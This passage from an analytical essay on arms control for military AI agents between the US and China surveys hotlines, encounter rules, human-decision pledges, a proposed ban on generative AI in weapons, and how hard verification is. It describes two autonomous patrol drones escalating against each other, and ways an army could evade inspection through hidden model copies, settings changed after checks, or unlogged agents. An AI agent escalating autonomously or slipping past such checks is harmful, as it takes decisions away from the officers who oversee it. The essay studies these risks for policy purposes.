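| Notice of certain deployments | The neighbour would know that an agent helps find targets near its border | Tells the rival where to put decoys | The notice, but not what it leaves out |
| Rules of conduct at sea and in the air | The agent's drones keep their distance from foreign craft | Some lost surveillance | Most of the drones' movements |
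| Human decision on named functions | An officer orders each strike, and perhaps checks each truck the agent rules out | Speed and staff | Very little |
| Moratorium on technical thresholds | The agent stays, but upgrades stop at an agreed line | A lost advantage if the rival cheats | Perhaps very large training runs |
| Ban on generative AI in weapon control | On a broad reading, the army gives up the agent | Most of the speed it gained | Very little |

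### Technical talks instead of a negotiated deal

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a commentary Brookings published in July, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose starting with steps that need no bargain. They recommend regular meetings where technical experts from the US and Chinese governments would tell each other how they test AI models for a few dangers and how they reduce those dangers. The initial list covers models that help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and unreliable models that could cause a disaster in critical infrastructure.

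MacCarthy and Schonander see the 2024 Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons as a model for an agreement in which neither side would make its precautions conditional on the other's. In their account, each government already had its own reasons for keeping the decision to use nuclear weapons with people, so they only had to negotiate the timing and context of the announcement. A promise like that needs little checking, because neither side expects to gain by breaking it.

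Others want more from the talks. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would put some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on America's. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, thinks the governments could define red lines, including one on autonomous military escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander consider both aims unrealistic until the two sides have built some trust.

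The independent precautions in their approach may never produce restraint if each state would hold its agents back only if the other did too, as in the Stag Hunt. The talks could still help, since a government that sees how carefully its rival tests its systems may expect more restraint from that rival. But the initial list doesn't include agents that help choose military targets, and even technical talks can move away from technical subjects. When the two governments met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss military AI, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the discussion turned to politics and trade.

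An exchange about military agents would also have to avoid revealing weaknesses. If one army explains that it tests its agent on plywood decoys but not inflatable ones, the other learns that inflatable decoys may fool it. The two could share methods, such as how many test cases to run after each update, and keep the cases themselves secret. The official dialogue may be moving toward sharing methods for AI in general. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*.

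### Shared definitions and a hotline

In September, Brookings published a more ambitious pair of proposals, one by Melanie Sisson and one by Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai. Sisson and Jiang both take part in the unofficial dialogue with Tsinghua University. Neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals when AsiaOne reported on them that month.

Jiang wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries can't use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy. The dialogue's American and Chinese teams have already done some of the groundwork by writing parallel glossaries, so that each side would know exactly what the other meant (Brookings, *glossary of artificial intelligence terms*). Writing separate glossaries is easier than agreeing on one definition, and comparing them shows where the two sides disagree. A good test case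 would be the officer who has 29 seconds to approve a strike option. If one government thinks he is in control and the other doesn't, a joint statement on human control commits them to very little. Writing about the November talks, Udinmwen (2026) similarly complains in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

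Jiang also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents. A government could use it to explain that a strange operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation before the other side treated it as an attack. The channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September is broader and vaguer. The American text refers to "SI incidents" and the Chinese text to "AI incidents", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The difference may only be in vocabulary, but neither quoted passage defines an incident. The channel was still under development on 12 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*.

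Lonergan classes the channel and the dialogue as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and easier to reach. They are easy to accept because they don't limit anyone's AI and include no verification or enforcement. But a hotline is useful only if the other side answers. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, cited by AsiaOne, points out that Chinese officials refused to take American calls about the "spy balloon" in February 2023. She says that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leadership has settled on a response, which can take days. That delay could be too long after the strike on the crane, when the neighbour might have only hours.

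A partial remedy would be to agree in advance on a few messages, such as "we are investigating", that a duty officer may send without asking anyone. Regular practice would also help. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two capitals need "a habit of talking" before a crisis occurs.

### Notice of deployments and rules for encounters

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches. That promise was easy to check because satellites can detect an unannounced launch. They cannot detect an army installing software, so notice of agents would work best for machines that others will encounter anyway. A navy could announce, for example, that its patrol craft in a certain strait may manoeuvre without a human operator. Notice about the launcher agent would be less useful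 to the neighbour and riskier for the army, since an enemy could learn from it where decoys might work.

Rules of conduct go a step further, and navies have used them for decades. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union required ships to keep clear of each other and barred them from simulating attacks by aiming weapons. In 2014 the American, Chinese and other navies adopted a voluntary code for unplanned encounters at sea, under which ships should also avoid pointing targeting radars at ships they meet.

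Such rules suit agents because they apply to what a craft does, whether a person or an AI is steering it. In the case of the two patrol drones that escalated against each other in the disputed strait, a minimum distance would have stopped the exchange at the first approach, and a ban on targeting radars would have stopped it at the next step.

Distance also gives people time to intervene, which they may otherwise lack. CNAS (2021) notes that both Chinese and American scholars have worried that combat could outpace human control, which the Chinese call a battlefield "singularity" and some Americans call "hyperwar". Two boats approaching head-on at 30 knots each take about 65 seconds to close a gap of two kilometres, which is enough for an alert officer to take over. Two aerial drones flying at 50 metres per second each would close it in 20 seconds, so they would need a gap of about 6.5 kilometres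 to give the officer the same time. The main difficulty is probably political, because states that dispute a strait may refuse any rule that seems to concede the other side's right to patrol it.

### Human decisions on named functions

Sisson proposes that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. She reasons that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the victim might not be able to tell an accident from an ordered attack. Jiang similarly suggests that AI should never decide by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and that energy, finance and healthcare should also be protected. Stokes and his colleagues, writing in Breaking Defense (2025), propose inviting the other nuclear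 powers to join the Biden–Xi pledge and having the two governments work out how to implement and verify it.

These rules would need careful drafting. If a network-defence agent responds to an intrusion by shutting down a foreign server that carries radar data, it has not obviously "started an attack". Sisson's rule would not cover that accident unless it also applied to active responses to intrusions.

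Requiring a human decision on each strike would not affect the launcher agent's use. That use would change a great deal if staff had to check every vehicle the agent rules out, but no rival could see whether they were doing so.

Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, give an unusual reason for wanting such rules anyway. Their position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, suggests that each country might do best to insist that its adversaries keep humans in control. A country wouldn't have to trust those humans, only to consider them less dangerous than a fully autonomous system. This is plausible for nuclear weapons but less so for targeting, where a government may be happy for its enemy to rely on an agent that performs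 badly.

### A moratorium or a ban

In a 2026 lecture at Tsinghua University, UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, suggested a moratorium on crossing critical technical thresholds, which scientists would define. He wanted the United States and China to take up the idea. Yang reports in *‘Machine warfare is coming’* that Geiss also considered a global convention on military AI unrealistic for now.

The report of the lecture names no threshold, and a good one would be hard to find. Scientists could base it on the length of task that an agent can complete, but that would not account for what the agent has permission to do. A combination of abilities might be a better threshold, such as being able to both choose targets and change its own permissions.

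The most demanding proposal comes from Mary Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University. In 2025, Cummings, in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, called for a ban on using generative AI, which includes language models, to "control, direct, guide or govern any weapon". Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Attacks often require judgment under great uncertainty. In 1991, for instance, American forces bombed an Iraqi plant with an English sign saying that it made baby milk. They believed the sign was a ruse to hide a weapons facility, and people still dispute whether it was.
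2. Generative AI hallucinates, meaning that it makes things up, and nobody can reliably predict when.
3. Human supervisors can't make up for this. A stream of false information under time pressure overloads them, and they start to accept whatever the system recommends.
4. Governments should therefore prohibit its use until researchers can predict hallucinations and developers have access to realistic test ranges.

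Cummings supports the argument with data on self-driving cars, which she considers the most advanced agentic AI in public use. About 10% of the crashes in federal data happened because the car failed to detect a real object, and about twice as many happened because it reacted to an object that wasn't there, usually by braking hard.

Some of her evidence is out of date. She cites a finding that GPT-4 produced a workable plan in only about 12% of attempts, and agents have improved greatly since. Her point about prediction is less dated, because strong models still fail unexpectedly at easy tasks. The third step also fits the experiments in which people missed hidden errors, though soldiers do not simply approve whatever a machine proposes.

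Cummings herself raises the main objection to a ban, which is that systems of this kind mature only through exposure to real-world conditions. A ban could therefore preserve the unreliability that justified it. She proposes test ranges to address this problem. By February 2026, in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us*, she preferred testing protocols and shared ranges to outright bans, although she still considered agentic AI highly unsuitable for weapons.

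Her ban would reach further than the Geneva texts. She writes that generative AI isn't ready for weapons "even as an assistive tool" and rules it out for targeting, so the launcher agent would be banned. An army that had reorganised its targeting around such agents would probably refuse. *AI and Arms Control* considers a total ban on military AI infeasible because the technology is general-purpose and widely available, but sees room for prohibiting specific uses. A ban on generative AI in targeting is specific enough, but it would be very hard to check, because a missile looks the same in flight whichever program chose its target.

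### Why software is hard to inspect

Fujimoto and Benz compare verifying AI with verifying the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, although the two looked alike from the outside. Experts built a detector that could tell them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. Both sides could accept the result because it was a physical measurement against an objective standard. Fujimoto and Benz find nothing comparable for AI, and no current way to verify that an advanced model won't make a catastrophic decision in a crisis. Researchers are studying what happens inside such models, but their methods don't yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept.

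Software is also easy to copy and change. A model is a large file of numbers called weights. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. An army could hand inspectors one copy and keep another. It could also let them confirm that the launcher agent needs approval for every strike, then change that setting after they left.

The same model can do both civilian and military work, so finding it on a military computer does not prove a violation. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has a similar problem. Fujimoto and Benz attribute its lack of a formal verification system to the number of governments and companies involved, the spread of research skills around the world, and the peaceful uses of most of the technology. They expect military AI to be even harder to verify because software is intangible and changes quickly.

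Inspection can also make a military agent less effective. An inspector who learns how the launcher agent distinguishes launchers from cranes also learns how to disguise a launcher as a crane. Counting missiles reveals some secrets too, but the missiles still work afterward.

### Declarations, logs and tests

Declarations are the simplest method and already a normal part of arms control. Each army could state which of its agents may act without approval, and where. The other side can't confirm a declaration by reading it, but even a false one can still help later. If a defector or a leaked document contradicts it, the violation is clear, whereas without a declaration there might only be a suspicion.

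Tamper-evident logs could make an army's own account of an accident more believable. They rely on hashes, which are short codes that a computer calculates from a file and that change completely if anyone alters one character. A system for two rival armies might work like this:

1. The software records each action of the agent, adds a random number so that nobody can guess the contents, and calculates a hash of the record.
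2. Every minute, it combines the new hashes into a single code and sends that code to the rival. The code reveals nothing about what the agent did.
3. After the strike on the crane, the army hands over the records that matter, along with only the hashes of the others.
4. The rival recalculates the codes. If they match the ones it received that night, nobody has altered the records since.

The neighbour could then see that the agent had labelled the crane as a launcher before the missile was fired. But matching codes don't show that the records were true or complete. An army could run a second agent without a log, or enter the false label in the log before a deliberate attack. The cryptography is old and in everyday use, so the hard part would be persuading rival armies to exchange such codes, which they are not known to do.

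Inspectors could also examine how an army tests its agents, or run their own tests. If they try 300 cases and see no failures, they can be about 95% confident that the agent fails less than 1% of the time on similar cases. At 600 strike options a day, that could still mean nearly six bad ones. Showing with the same confidence that the agent averages fewer than one a day would take about 1,800 cases without a failure. The army might then replace the model a month later, and the results might not apply to the new one.

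Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, identify three difficulties with such tests: making sure inspectors get the right model, protecting both sides' secrets, and designing tests that measure what matters. A sealed area on a chip that runs only code both sides have approved could help with the first two. Basic versions were nearly available in 2024, but they doubted that existing chips could withstand attacks by a determined state. They considered the third difficulty unsolved. Inspectors can already review written test procedures, but this shows only that an army knows how to be careful.

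### Monitoring chips and watching conduct

Much of the research on verifying AI agreements concerns computing hardware, because advanced chips are physical objects from a narrow supply chain. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of checking. Three use technology: security features built into chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and ordinary intelligence work.

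Some security features are already common in chips, but states could probably get around all three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The layers that rely on people are available sooner, but their effectiveness is uncertain because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about whistleblowers and interviews, and say inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips immediately if governments let them in.

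The bigger problem for military agents is scale. Baker and colleagues designed their layers for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, such as training a leading model. But one server with eight high-end chips can hold a trained trillion-parameter model, and a headquarters might need only a few such servers. Chip monitoring might help enforce a moratorium on training more powerful models, but it would not detect an army giving an existing agent permission to fire.

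Scher and Thiergart suggest locking a model's weights inside a closely monitored data centre, which would at least reveal where it runs. That can't work for models whose weights anyone can download, and MacCarthy and Schonander note that these include almost all Chinese models. Fujimoto and Benz hypothesise that limits on computing power would reduce risk more reliably for military AI than for AI in general, and they propose research to test this. The hypothesis looks doubtful for planning agents, whose danger depends more on what they are allowed to do than on how much computing power went into them.

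Monitoring how forces behave requires no new technology. Navies already record encounters on radar and video, so each side could check for itself whether the other had followed a rule about distance or the use of targeting radars. But neither side can observe whether a person made the other's decisions. A drone that reacts in a tenth of a second clearly didn't wait for a person, but one that reacts after thirty seconds may have waited for an officer or may have been programmed to delay.

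Two navies could solve part of this problem by combining methods. They could agree on minimum distances for uncrewed craft in one strait, exchange log codes for those craft, and open the relevant records after a collision. Each navy could observe most violations directly, and the logs would help it tell whether a violation was accidental or ordered. These measures would do little for the launcher agent, because its most important choices can't be observed from outside the headquarters. A rule for that agent would have to be one that its own army wanted to keep even if nobody else could check.
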